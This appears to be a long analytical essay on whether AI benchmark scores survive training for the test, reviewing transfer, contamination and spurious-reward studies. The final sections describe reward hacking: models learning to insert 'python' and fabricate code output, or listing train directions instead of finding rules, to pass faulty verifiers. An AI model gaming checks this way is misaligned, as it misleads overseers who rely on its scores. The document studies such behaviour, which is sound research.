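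*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional one doesn't seem to be what Goodhart was talking about. The second objection is a good one for benchmarks. The noise was there from the start, so the relationship between score and ability doesn't collapse when people choose the top score, and a benchmark with only this problem would still be a decent guide.

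The damage from heavy optimisation depends on how large the gap between score and ability can become. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps occur (the tail of the distribution). If training methods never inflate a score by more than a few points, the highest-scoring model will usually still be a good one. But if one method in a thousand produces a perfect score with no ability behind it, a developer who searches hard enough for high scores will find that method.

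### Where the effort goes

Economists modelled this problem long before language models existed. Holmstrom and Milgrom considered an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. If the employer rewards the measured tasks, the employee works harder on them but gives less attention to the rest. Their main example was a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills that standardised exams measure. Prendergast (1999) gives the example of a baseball player paid for home runs, who may try to hit one when the team needs something else.

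Suppose an AI developer has ten units of effort, which might be staff time or computing power. Each unit spent on general ability adds 1 point to the model's score on every test. Each unit spent on one published test adds 3 points on that test and none on any other.

| Units on general ability | Units on the published test | Gain on the published test | Gain on every other test |
|---|---|---|---|
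| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 0 |

A developer judged only by the published score will spend all ten units on the test. The score rises by 30 points, but the model's general ability does not improve. Anyone who assumed the score still measured general ability would think this developer had made three times as much progress as one that spent everything on general ability.

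Most developers also care about how well their models work for customers. Suppose a share *v* of the developer's reward depends on the published score and the rest on general ability. A unit of effort then earns a reward of 1 if spent on general ability and 3*v* if spent on the test, so working on the test is more rewarding whenever *v* is above one third. In practice, the last few points on a test take more effort than the first few, so developers would usually divide their effort between the two.

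Judging developers by their average score on more tests reduces the incentive to train for any one of them. With *n* published tests, a unit of effort put into general ability still adds 1 point to the average, while a unit put into one test adds only 3 ÷ *n*. Training for a test therefore adds more than improving general ability when there are two tests, the same when there are three, and less when there are four or more. This is a good argument for broad indices, but it assumes that each test needs its own preparation. If one set of practice problems raises the scores on six mathematics tests, those six count as roughly one test in this calculation.

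Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI benchmarks more formally. A designer publishes a weighted score, and a developer responds by investing in whatever raises it most cheaply, with some aversion to risk. In the simplest case, the best weight for a test question is

weight = *w* × *x* ÷ (*x* + *r* × *s*)

where *w* is the value to society of doing well on the question, *x* is how easily investment improves the result, *s* is the noise in the result and *r* is the developer's aversion to risk. A question with *w* = 1 and *x* = 4 gets a weight of 0.8 if *r* × *s* is 1, but only 0.5 if *r* × *s* is 4. Most benchmarks instead give every question the same weight. Using small open models, Haupt and colleagues estimated that training on sample answers was the cheapest way to improve half of the questions they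 examined, reinforcement learning was cheapest for a third, and more pretraining for only 14%. Equal weights would therefore push developers towards questions that respond to sample answers.

This is useful for deciding which skills a benchmark should encourage, though results from such small models may not carry over to leading models. It is less useful for detecting inflated scores, because the basic form of the model counts any improvement on a valuable question as a benefit to society, even if the improvement comes from a leaked answer.

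Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best way to pay an employee, even when some of the work can be measured well. A developer could follow this advice internally by not rewarding its staff for benchmark scores. The advice is harder to apply to the company as a whole, because customers and investors will go on comparing scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured tasks to one employee, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another. A developer could divide its staff this way, but both teams would usually be changing the same model and competing for the same computers.

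### When training leaves the score informative

A test can still be useful when developers can train on it. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but not unfixable. In at least three situations, a score remains useful even if the developer trained for the test.

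Training for a test doesn't undermine it if the test covers everything that matters. Suppose an examiner picks a new number below a billion each time and asks how many divisors it has. However hard a developer trains a model for this test, the only practical way for the model to get full marks is to count divisors correctly, so the score remains a good measure of that skill. A company that needs a model only to reconcile its own invoices, and tests it on a fair sample of new ones, should be glad if developers train for the test. No benchmark could cover general intelligence so completely, but some may cover most of what a particular buyer wants.

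Scores can also stay informative if everyone prepares equally. In a hypothetical example from an article in Education Next, a magazine about schools, every school spends three weeks preparing for the same test. Differences in scores would still closely follow differences in achievement, and the main harm would be three weeks of lost teaching. If training for a benchmark adds 20 points to every new model, the benchmark still ranks them correctly, so a buyer can use it to choose between them. But a forecaster who compares them with last year's models, which weren't trained for the benchmark, will overestimate progress by 20 points. In practice, preparation is probably less even, because companies differ in how much they care about any given test.

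The most important exception is transfer, meaning improvement on tasks the model was not trained on. *DeepSeekMath* reports some evidence of it. The model's reinforcement learning used only questions related to two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, yet the model improved on every benchmark DeepSeek reported, including those left out of this stage. The benchmarks left out were also tests of mathematics, some of them in Chinese, so the result is little evidence of transfer to writing or law.

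In the ten-unit example, transfer was zero. Suppose instead that each unit spent on the published test adds 3 points there and *t* points to every other test. If *t* is 3, transfer is complete. The published score rises as fast as general ability, and training on the test is the best use of the units. If *t* is 0.5, ten units add 30 points to the published score and 5 points elsewhere, whereas spending them on general ability would have added 10. If *t* is 1, the published score rises three times as much as the other scores, but the model does as well on the other tests as it would have if the developer had spent the units on general ability.

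## How far gains from training carry beyond the test

In the ten-unit example, the value of training on a test depended on *t*, the number of points that each unit of that training adds to the model's other scores. Several teams have run experiments that bear on *t*, mostly by training small models and then testing them on something else. Many used Alibaba's Qwen models, which anyone can download and train further. The results are mixed. In one experiment, training on mathematics made a model better at programming and at answering questions in conversation. In others, reported gains shrank when another team repeated the test, or appeared even though the training had rewarded answers at random.

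### Practising on the test itself

Many benchmarks come in two parts, a training split for practice and a test split for the final score. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured how much a developer would gain by cheating and practising on the test split. They used GRPO to train one copy of a model on each split, then gave both copies the test. Their Oracle Performance Gap is

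gap = (score of the copy trained on the test split − score of the copy trained on the training split) ÷ score of the copy trained on the test split

The "oracle" is the copy that has seen the test questions. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training split | Trained on test split | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
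| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler (competition mathematics) | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% |

Training on the test itself gave almost no advantage. The advantage stayed below 2% with a smaller Qwen model, with a Llama model from Meta, with DAPO instead of GRPO, and on other medicine and logic tests. The large gain on HeadQA may be a mistake, because the starting scores of both Qwen models are identical to those another table in the paper gives for different, trained models.

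Held-out tests are a poor defence against contamination when a model trained on the test questions scores little or no better than a copy trained only on the public split. The scores then can't show which copy saw the test questions, and a developer can get the full benefit of a leak by training on the public split. Chen and colleagues conclude that success on unseen questions is no longer good enough evidence of generalisation.

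But we would also expect a gap of zero if the model had really learned to solve this kind of problem. Cheating was also oddly ineffective in this experiment. The copy that practised on the MATH test questions still got 26% of them wrong, so it can't have memorised all the answers. The training was fairly light, with five passes through the questions, and more passes would presumably have opened up a gap.

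The paper contrasts these results with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample solutions. The gap on MATH was then 35%, but the two copies scored 42.0% and 64.2%, both below the 68.8% the model scored before any training. This version of fine-tuning damaged the model, so the contrast is not very informative.

### Distant problems, harder problems and changed rules

A test split shows that a model can solve more problems of the same kind, but not how far its ability extends. To measure this, Chen and colleagues placed 44,785 mathematics problems in embedding space, where similar texts lie close together. They trained a model on 2,000 problems from one small region, then tested it on five groups of 80 problems at increasing distances from that region. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

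| Model | Nearest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7 billion parameters | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The gain falls steadily with distance for both models, which is decent evidence that transfer fades as problems become less familiar. The paper also claims that narrow training hurts performance on the most distant problems. The evidence for this is weaker, because the losses there amount to two or three problems out of 80, and the larger model improved in four of the five groups.

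A second experiment sorted MATH problems into five difficulty levels and trained a separate copy of the model on each. Training on hard problems helped with easy ones more than the reverse. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest level solved 32.5% of new problems at the hardest level. One trained on the hardest level solved 47.5% of them and did almost as well as the first on easy problems. For the larger model, the difference on the hardest problems was only 2.5 points, probably a single problem. The researchers used scores on this same test to choose which saved version of each model to report, which would exaggerate the benefits of training.

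The larger model may have memorised some of its training problems. After training on a set of the hardest problems, it solved 64% of them, up from 52%, but its score on new problems of the same difficulty rose only from 50% to 52.5%. An average over all five difficulty levels would hide most of this gap. The smaller model did not show the same pattern, so the gap may be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues then gave the models problems with altered mathematical rules. The usual way to count the divisors of a number is to factorise it, add one to each exponent and multiply the results. One altered problem told the model to add the results instead. By that rule 12, which is 2² × 3, has 3 + 2 = 5 "divisors", but the model multiplied as usual and answered 6. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on a set of altered ones, and the smaller model's fell from 64.2%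 to 36.0%.

Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 5% unsolvable and 7% ambiguous, too few to explain the fall. But the comparison covers only trained models. The original model might have ignored the new rules just as often, in which case reinforcement learning didn't cause the failure. The paper calls the result "definitive evidence" that the model recites knowledge instead of reasoning. That seems too strong, because the model followed the new rules in two-fifths of the problems.

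### Right answers without the right method

Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, chose two puzzles for which they could check more than the final answer.

In activity scheduling, the model gets a list of activities with start and end times and has to choose as many as possible without any overlapping. A simple method that always works is to sort the activities by end time, take the first, and then take each later one that starts after the last chosen activity has ended. In the other puzzle, the model gets a column of numbers and has to find the longest sequence that rises as you read down, with skips allowed. In the column 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the answer is 335, 452, 606, which has length 3. The researchers generated only puzzles with a single best solution, so they could mark both the number (of activities, or of items in the sequence) and the exact list of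 items.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on columns and schedules of certain lengths and tested it on other lengths, taking its most common answer over 256 attempts at each puzzle. On scheduling, training that rewarded only the correct number raised the share of correct numbers from 24% to 68%, and the share of correct lists from 0.4% to 34%. The gain in correct lists looks like a real improvement, because the model was never rewarded for the list. Rewarding the exact list instead raised the share of correct lists to 72%.

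On the rising-sequence puzzle, by contrast, a model rewarded for giving the right length soon stopped showing any working and just wrote down a number. It got better at giving the length, and its most common answer was right for 58% of puzzles, but its most common list of the items in the sequence was right for about 8%. Rewarding the model for the right list raised the share of correct lists to 42%.

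Alam and Rastogi think the model learned to estimate the length from surface features of the column. They trained a simple statistical program to predict the model's answers from features such as how often the numbers rise and how long the column is. Its predictions were off by an average of 2.7 for the untrained model and 0.27 for the trained one. This result is not conclusive, because some of the features come from patience sorting, a standard method for solving the puzzle, so a model that solved it properly would be predictable too. The large difference between how often the model got the length right and how often it got the list right is better evidence of a shortcut.

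Even on scheduling, it is unclear what the model learned. It usually began by writing out a "sorted" list, as the textbook method requires, but that list was completely right only about 2% of the time at best, so the answer evidently did not come from the sorting step. When the researchers rewarded the sorting step alone, accuracy fell to almost zero because the model gave the sorted list as its final answer. The evidence covers only two puzzles and mainly one model, but it suggests that how much a model learns depends a lot on how much of its work the verifier checks.

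### When repeating the test shrinks the gain

To test whether a gain transfers, one first has to establish that the gain is real, which is difficult on AIME because each year's set has only 30 questions. If a model has an independent 30% chance on each question, luck alone typically moves its score by about 8 points from one run to the next. Averaging ten runs cuts that variation to under 3 points.

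Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each on AIME 2024 and two other tests. They changed only the random seed, the number that determines which of its possible replies a model gives. The standard deviation of the scores ranged from 5 to 15 points. Changing the temperature, a setting for how much the model varies its wording, moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same test on a different computer cluster could move them by up to 8. A 5-point gain from a single run may therefore reflect chance or the test setup rather than a better model.

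Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested several published models under uniform conditions. The three trained models below all started from the same small DeepSeek model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and received further reinforcement learning. Tu and colleagues collected the published scores.

| Model | Published, AIME 2024 | Rerun, AIME 2024 | Rerun, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 28.7% | 22.3% |
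| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 34.7% | 24.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 30.3% |

Open-RS3's apparent gain of 18 points shrinks to 1 when measured from the starting model's 28.7%. DeepScaleR keeps about 8 of its 14 points and improves by the same amount on AIME 2025, so its gain carried over to a newer exam. Tu and colleagues reran the three trained models on AIME 2024 and got similar results (30.9%, 31.5% and 38.5%).

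Tu and colleagues compared 14 published scores with reruns that used equal numbers of attempts, the same verifier and similar prompts. The published score was higher in eight cases and lower in six, with an average excess of about 2 points. They compared final scores, so the results don't directly show what share of each gain survives.

Hochlehnert and colleagues found larger and more reliable gains when reinforcement learning started from a model with less previous training. Oat-Zero, a trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 79.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, compared with 64.3% for the original model. Its score rose from 20.7% to 28.0% on AIME 2024, but only from 8.7% to 8.8% on AIME 2025. The researchers see this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the training improved performance on the older tests but not on mathematics generally.

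The 2025 exam may be harder. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) compares several models on AIME exams going back to 1983, and most did substantially worse on those of 1994 and 2025. The exam being new cannot explain the 1994 result. A weak model that solves fewer than three of 30 questions also has little chance to show a modest improvement.

More guessing can also raise a score. Tu and colleagues found a clearer example of this than the two DeepSeek models. Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 factual questions unanswered, while a version trained with reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions both models attempted, accuracy was 17.4% before training and 17.1% after. The trained model would get a higher total score only because it answered more questions. Supervised fine-tuning had nearly the same effect, leaving 76 unanswered, so the problem isn't limited to RLVR.

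### Questions the model had already seen

Contamination can also make a gain misleading. Tu and colleagues tested for it by giving models only the first 80% of a problem and asking them to continue. A model usually can't work out the answer without the rest of the question, so a correct answer suggests that the problem was in its training data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 58.0% of MATH-500 problems correctly under these conditions, compared with 2.8% for a small Llama model.

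The Qwen model got none right on AIME 2025, which is newer, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the model solves only about 9% of those questions when it can read them in full. The comparison with Llama is stronger evidence, and so is a control on general knowledge questions, where Qwen models had no consistent advantage at completing the text. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that the Qwen2.5-Math technical report acknowledges possible contamination, because the training and validation sets of MATH are so similar.

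This matters for many of the experiments above because so much research on RLVR uses Qwen models and MATH problems. If a model has partly memorized the answers, reinforcement learning may just teach it to recall them more reliably. But the probe can miss a model trained on a paraphrase or translation, and outsiders can't check the result against Alibaba's training data.

### Learning from random rewards

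In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on ordinary mathematics problems but replaced the verifier that determined rewards with progressively worse ones.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| The toss of a coin | 21.4 |
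| Any answer written inside a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss, which contain no information about mathematics, gave Qwen almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. But random and wrong rewards left Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models about where they started, or made them worse. On AIME 2025, correct rewards worked clearly better even for Qwen, and the other rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

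In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to GRPO's limit on how far a probability can move in one round. Without that limit, the pushes towards and away from a given piece of text should cancel out. If the limit is 20%, a fragment with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, but one with a probability of 0.90 never reaches its limit, since 1.08 is impossible. The limit therefore holds back unlikely text more than likely text, and training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

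Qwen2.5-Math often writes code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 answers contained code, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with spurious rewards, more than 90% of its answers contained code.

The shift toward code can explain only part of the gain. Weighting the two accuracies by 65% for code and 35% for the rest gives 49.4%, the model's score before training. Raising the share of code to 90% gives 57.6%, 8 points higher, and even 100% code gives only 60.9%. The remaining 10 points or more must come from something else, such as fewer mistakes within each style of answer.

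Part of the answer may be that the starting score was too low. In *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including Shao and colleagues' paper, with official or standardised ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same starting model at 64.3%, about 15 points higher than Shao and colleagues did. From that higher baseline, random rewards add about 6 points and correct rewards add about 14. Shao and colleagues themselves report that even an irrelevant prompt can sometimes raise the model's score. A better prompt might therefore have produced much of the gain from random rewards without any training.

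Contamination is the main rival explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included the older benchmarks, and introduces a program that generates arithmetic problems no model can have seen. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, only correct rewards gave stable gains on these problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) accepts the contamination explanation and investigates how training with spurious rewards switches a model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

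More recent results make it harder to attribute such gains entirely to Qwen's training data. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an early version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts that contained no mathematics problems. Each prompt had only an instruction to solve the problem and show the reasoning, followed by random fragments of text. The model's accuracy on a held-out test rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the result was very different. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, although Llama had gained little in the earlier study.

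The model can't have learned arithmetic from random text and coin tosses, so it must have had most of that ability already. The low initial score showed only that it didn't use the ability when asked. *Checking the Checkers* describes the dispute about causes as open, since the studies used different prompts, limits and models. But under any of the explanations, a large gain on an old benchmark is poor evidence that a model has learned something new. A random-reward control would help separate new learning from this effect, and is easy to add when training a small model.

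### Evidence that training does transfer

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on the other side in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems only. One learned by GRPO from whether its answers were right or wrong, and the other by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from a larger model. They tested both on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks (science questions, programming, planning and medical exams), and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation. The table gives average scores. The 51.0% average is recalculated from the four individual scores because the paper misprints it as 60.0.

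| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

Reinforcement learning improved the model's performance in all three groups, although the model was trained only on mathematics. Its programming score rose from 29.7% to 40.6%, and its score on GPQA Diamond rose from 42.6% to 57.7%. Fine-tuning improved its performance in mathematics almost as much but made it much worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

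In terms of the ten-unit example, every 3 points gained in mathematics came with about 2.4 points on other reasoning tasks and 0.9 on the rest. By that measure *t* is far from zero. But about two thirds of the gain on other reasoning came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without that test, the 2.4 points fall to 1.1. The original model had also received no training in following instructions, so some of its scores may have been low because its answers were in the wrong form. For example, its score for answering questions in conversation rose from 10% to 28.2%. The random-reward experiments show that almost any training can correct that kind of failure. Huan and colleagues had no random-reward control, so we can't say how much of the transfer they found was new ability.

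Even so, the improvements in programming and science are hard to dismiss, and there is a plausible mechanism for them. In reinforcement learning the model practises on its own attempts, so training mostly adjusts how often it does things it could already do, whereas in fine-tuning it has to copy another model's style. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much less than fine-tuning did. The likelihood of logical words like "But" and "So", which are useful in any subject, changed most.

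They also examined more than 20 models that other teams had tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that had improved at mathematics did not carry the improvement over to other fields, but those trained with reinforcement learning did consistently better. These models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is more convincing.

Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that supervised fine-tuning generalises better than reinforcement learning. This is compatible with the findings of Huan's team, although the two look opposed, because the teams tested different subjects. Hochlehnert's team tested only mathematics, where imitating a stronger model can teach new techniques that help on any exam. Huan's team looked for effects outside mathematics and found that fine-tuning hurt performance there. A developer could reasonably use both methods, as many do.

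Tu and colleagues review other research suggesting that the amount of transfer depends on the subject. Models get better at mathematics, programming and science after reinforcement learning in other subjects, perhaps because pretraining covers these three so well. They improve at logic puzzles, simulations and work with tables mainly when they practise those tasks directly. The review also cites a test of 58 unfamiliar instructions about how to write a reply, which showed that models had overfitted to the few instructions developers usually train on. Further RLVR did improve how well they followed new ones.

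On balance, the experiments suggest that *t* is above zero for subjects close to the one trained on and smaller for more distant ones. This gives some support to the premise that training raises a score faster than it raises general ability, but not to the stronger claim that such training improves only test results.

### What an experiment on a frontier model would need

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers knew what they had added in the last stage of training, but with few exceptions, such as OLMo, they did not know everything the model had been trained on before that. Developers of leading models do not publish what they used in the last stage or in earlier ones.

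It isn't clear whether gains would transfer more or less at a larger scale. Bigger models may transfer more because they have more knowledge to connect. Leading developers also train on many subjects at once, which should discourage narrow shortcuts. But these developers can do far more training on tasks that resemble benchmarks. Chen and colleagues' experiment used only light training, so its results are little evidence of what months of training would do.

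A developer could settle much of this by repeating only the last stage of training. It would take one pretrained model, make three copies, and give each the same amount of reinforcement learning:

- The control copy practises on the developer's usual tasks, after staff have removed everything that resembles a chosen benchmark.
- The benchmark copy gets the same mixture, except that tasks built to resemble the benchmark replace a tenth of it.
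- The coin-toss copy gets the same tasks as the benchmark copy, but with random rewards for that tenth.

The developer would first search all its training data, including the pretraining data, for the benchmark's questions. Outsiders would write a broad set of other tasks and keep them secret until training had finished. Some of these tasks should be unlike anything in the benchmark, and the markers shouldn't know which copy produced each answer. Every copy would get the same number of attempts and a well-chosen prompt, and the markers would count refusals separately from wrong answers.

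The set would have to be large, because even with 5,000 independent questions and accuracy near 50%, chance typically shifts the difference between two copies' scores by about 1 point. Training results also vary by chance, so the developer would need to train each version several times, which would be the main expense for a leading model. Shorter training runs would save money but could miss effects that appear only later.

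Suppose the benchmark copy beat the control copy by 10 points on the benchmark. If it also led by 8 points on the outsiders' tasks, training for that benchmark would be a good way to improve the model, and the score would remain a fair guide to its ability. If it had no lead on those tasks, or fell behind, the benchmark would have become a measure of practice. The coin-toss copy would show how much of either lead came from drawing out abilities the model already had. One such experiment would answer the question for one benchmark and one model, and the answer might well differ between programming and mathematics.

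## What happens when the verifier can be satisfied without the task

In most of the transfer experiments, the verifier marked answers correctly unless the researchers had deliberately made it useless. In practice, verifiers are usually right most of the time and wrong in particular ways that a model can learn. Reward hacking means satisfying the verifier without doing the task. Training can produce this behaviour without any cunning on the model's part, although the term suggests otherwise.

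### False acceptance and false rejection

A verifier makes a false acceptance when it passes a wrong answer and a false rejection when it fails a right one. In the divisor example, passing a list of numbers because it contains "24" is a false acceptance, and failing "twenty-four" is a false rejection.

Verifiers often reject right answers and accept wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of a rule-based mathematics verifier in which more than 38% of the answers marked wrong were right. Language-model judges tend instead to accept wrong answers. In another study the paper cites, judges accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that opened with a harmless stock phrase.

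A verifier's errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on the content of the question or answer, as in both divisor examples.

Random errors do less harm than one might expect. Suppose a verifier randomly accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. A right answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so training still favours right answers. In general,

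average reward = (1 − *a* − *b*) × true reward + *a*

where *a* is the false acceptance rate and *b* the false rejection rate. Right answers earn more on average as long as *a* + *b* is less than 1. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, cite one study in which training tolerated random flips of up to 40% of the rewards with little loss of performance.

Systematic false acceptance is more dangerous because RLVR tends to find and reinforce it. Suppose a model faces 1,000 problems that are too hard for it, and 1% of its attempts take a form that the verifier wrongly accepts. With eight attempts per problem, about 77 of the 1,000 groups will contain at least one such attempt. It will usually be the only success in its group, so GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. If training doubles the frequency of these attempts, about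 149 groups will contain one in the next round, and another doubling raises that to 279. Random false acceptances don't build up in this way because the accepted answers have little in common, so reinforcing them pushes the model in no particular direction, whereas a trick that works on every problem is reinforced in the same direction every time.

### Training with verifiers that are wrong in known ways

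Cai and colleagues trained small models on mathematics with the error rates above, *a* = 10% and *b* = 20%. They also derived a correction that replaces each reward with (reward − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a* − *b*). A pass then counts as 1.29 and a fail as −0.14, so a right answer earns 1 on average and a wrong one earns 0. Training with the corrected rewards did nearly as well as training with exact rewards.

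They then made the errors depend partly on format. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of right answers in a standard format, but 45% of those in riskier formats such as decimals. Training with this verifier lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%. Two versions of the correction raised the average to 31.2% and 31.9%. Some of that gain may come from a change in the training method, because the researchers bypassed GRPO's usual way of turning rewards into advantages, which would have cancelled the correction. The correction gives every pass the same credit, so it can't distinguish a right answer from a trick that always passes.

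Egashira and colleagues studied systematic errors more directly. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Both models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when trained with an exact verifier. The researchers then built one kind of error at a time into the training verifier and used the exact verifier to track real performance.

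| Error built into the verifier | Effect on real performance |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, similar final score |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final score |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stops improving early |
| Accepts any reply containing "Certainly" | Stops improving early |
| Accepts any reply containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

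False rejections mostly caused delays, because models could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model learned to do its sums in Chinese, and the other learned to write in a way that the language detector misclassified.

False acceptances did lasting damage. With the verifier that accepted near misses, almost every attempt earned a reward by about step 50, which left GRPO with almost nothing to learn from. The two keywords had different effects because the model could open with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, but to use the word "python", it wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output. In one case it gave −33.054 when the right answer was 79.637.

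The verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes well. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it accepted fewer wrong answers. The researchers also tried many short phrases as triggers. Performance collapsed when the phrase was common at first and tended to appear with wrong answers. Rare phrases that appeared with right answers spread, and performance levelled off.

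However, rare phrases that went with wrong answers died out, so a rare error that always earns a reward does not always become common. These models could already solve a fifth of the sums, so they could also earn rewards by solving them honestly. On the 1,000 problems in the earlier example, only the trick earns rewards.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested verifiers that check a model's reasons rather than its answers. An access-control program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. The model has to say which features determined the decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the researchers could calculate exactly which features mattered. Their exact verifier rewards an explanation for including those features and penalises it for including others.

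One of the faulty verifiers checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. Suppose three features matter. An explanation that cites only those three gets full marks from both the faulty verifier and the exact one. An explanation that cites those three plus five others still gets full marks from the faulty verifier, but only about 0.55 from the exact one. The model scored 0.731 on the exact verifier before training. The table shows its score on that verifier after 150 training steps, with a second figure where the researchers ran the training twice.

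| Verifier used in training | Exact score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Has one of the program's rules missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge identifies the cited features | 0.865 |
| Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.714 |
| Rewards citing relevant features, ignores extra ones | 0.692 |
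| Asks only whether the cited features are enough | 0.667, 0.639 |

In the first run with the last verifier, the model scored 0.940 on that verifier while its exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Anyone watching only the reward would have thought training was going very well. The verifier that checked only the decision did little harm, but the model learned almost nothing from it, because every attempt got the decision right and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update.

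Here, a 15% chance of randomly misreading each of ten features corrupted about 80% of explanations and did damage close to that from the worst systematic errors. In ten further runs with other settings, the model again did worse with the last verifier than with the exact one, but by only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. The researchers could not explain the difference. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size, and the evidence covers only models of about 4 billion parameters.

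### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found reward hacking in models that companies had already released. They tested the models on SLR-Bench, which has 1,000 logic puzzles about trains. In a simple case, train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west. The model has to state a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

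A model can instead reply that train 0 goes east and train 1 goes west. This gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle, so a verifier that checks only the directions will accept it. But it explains nothing and would be useless for a third train.

To expose such answers, the researchers rename the trains and check the same reply again. An answer is a shortcut if it passes the first check but fails the second. If train 0 becomes train A and still has its red car, the rule about red cars still correctly classifies it as eastbound, but the list fails because it doesn't include train A.

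The accompanying *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* reports that GPT-5 found real rules for 81.8% of the puzzles and took 4 shortcuts. GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model, found real rules for 47% at its medium setting and took 368 shortcuts. A verifier that checked only the directions would have ranked GPT-5 Nano higher, passing it on about 84% of the puzzles and GPT-5 on about 82%.

Helff and colleagues describe the behaviour as specific to models trained with RLVR, but this seems too simple, because many reasoning models on the leaderboard took no shortcuts. One of these, Gemini 3 Flash, found real rules for 80.8% of the puzzles. Models that took shortcuts did so mostly on the harder puzzles. GPT-5 Mini took none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 83 at high, so more time to think gave it more opportunity to find shortcuts.

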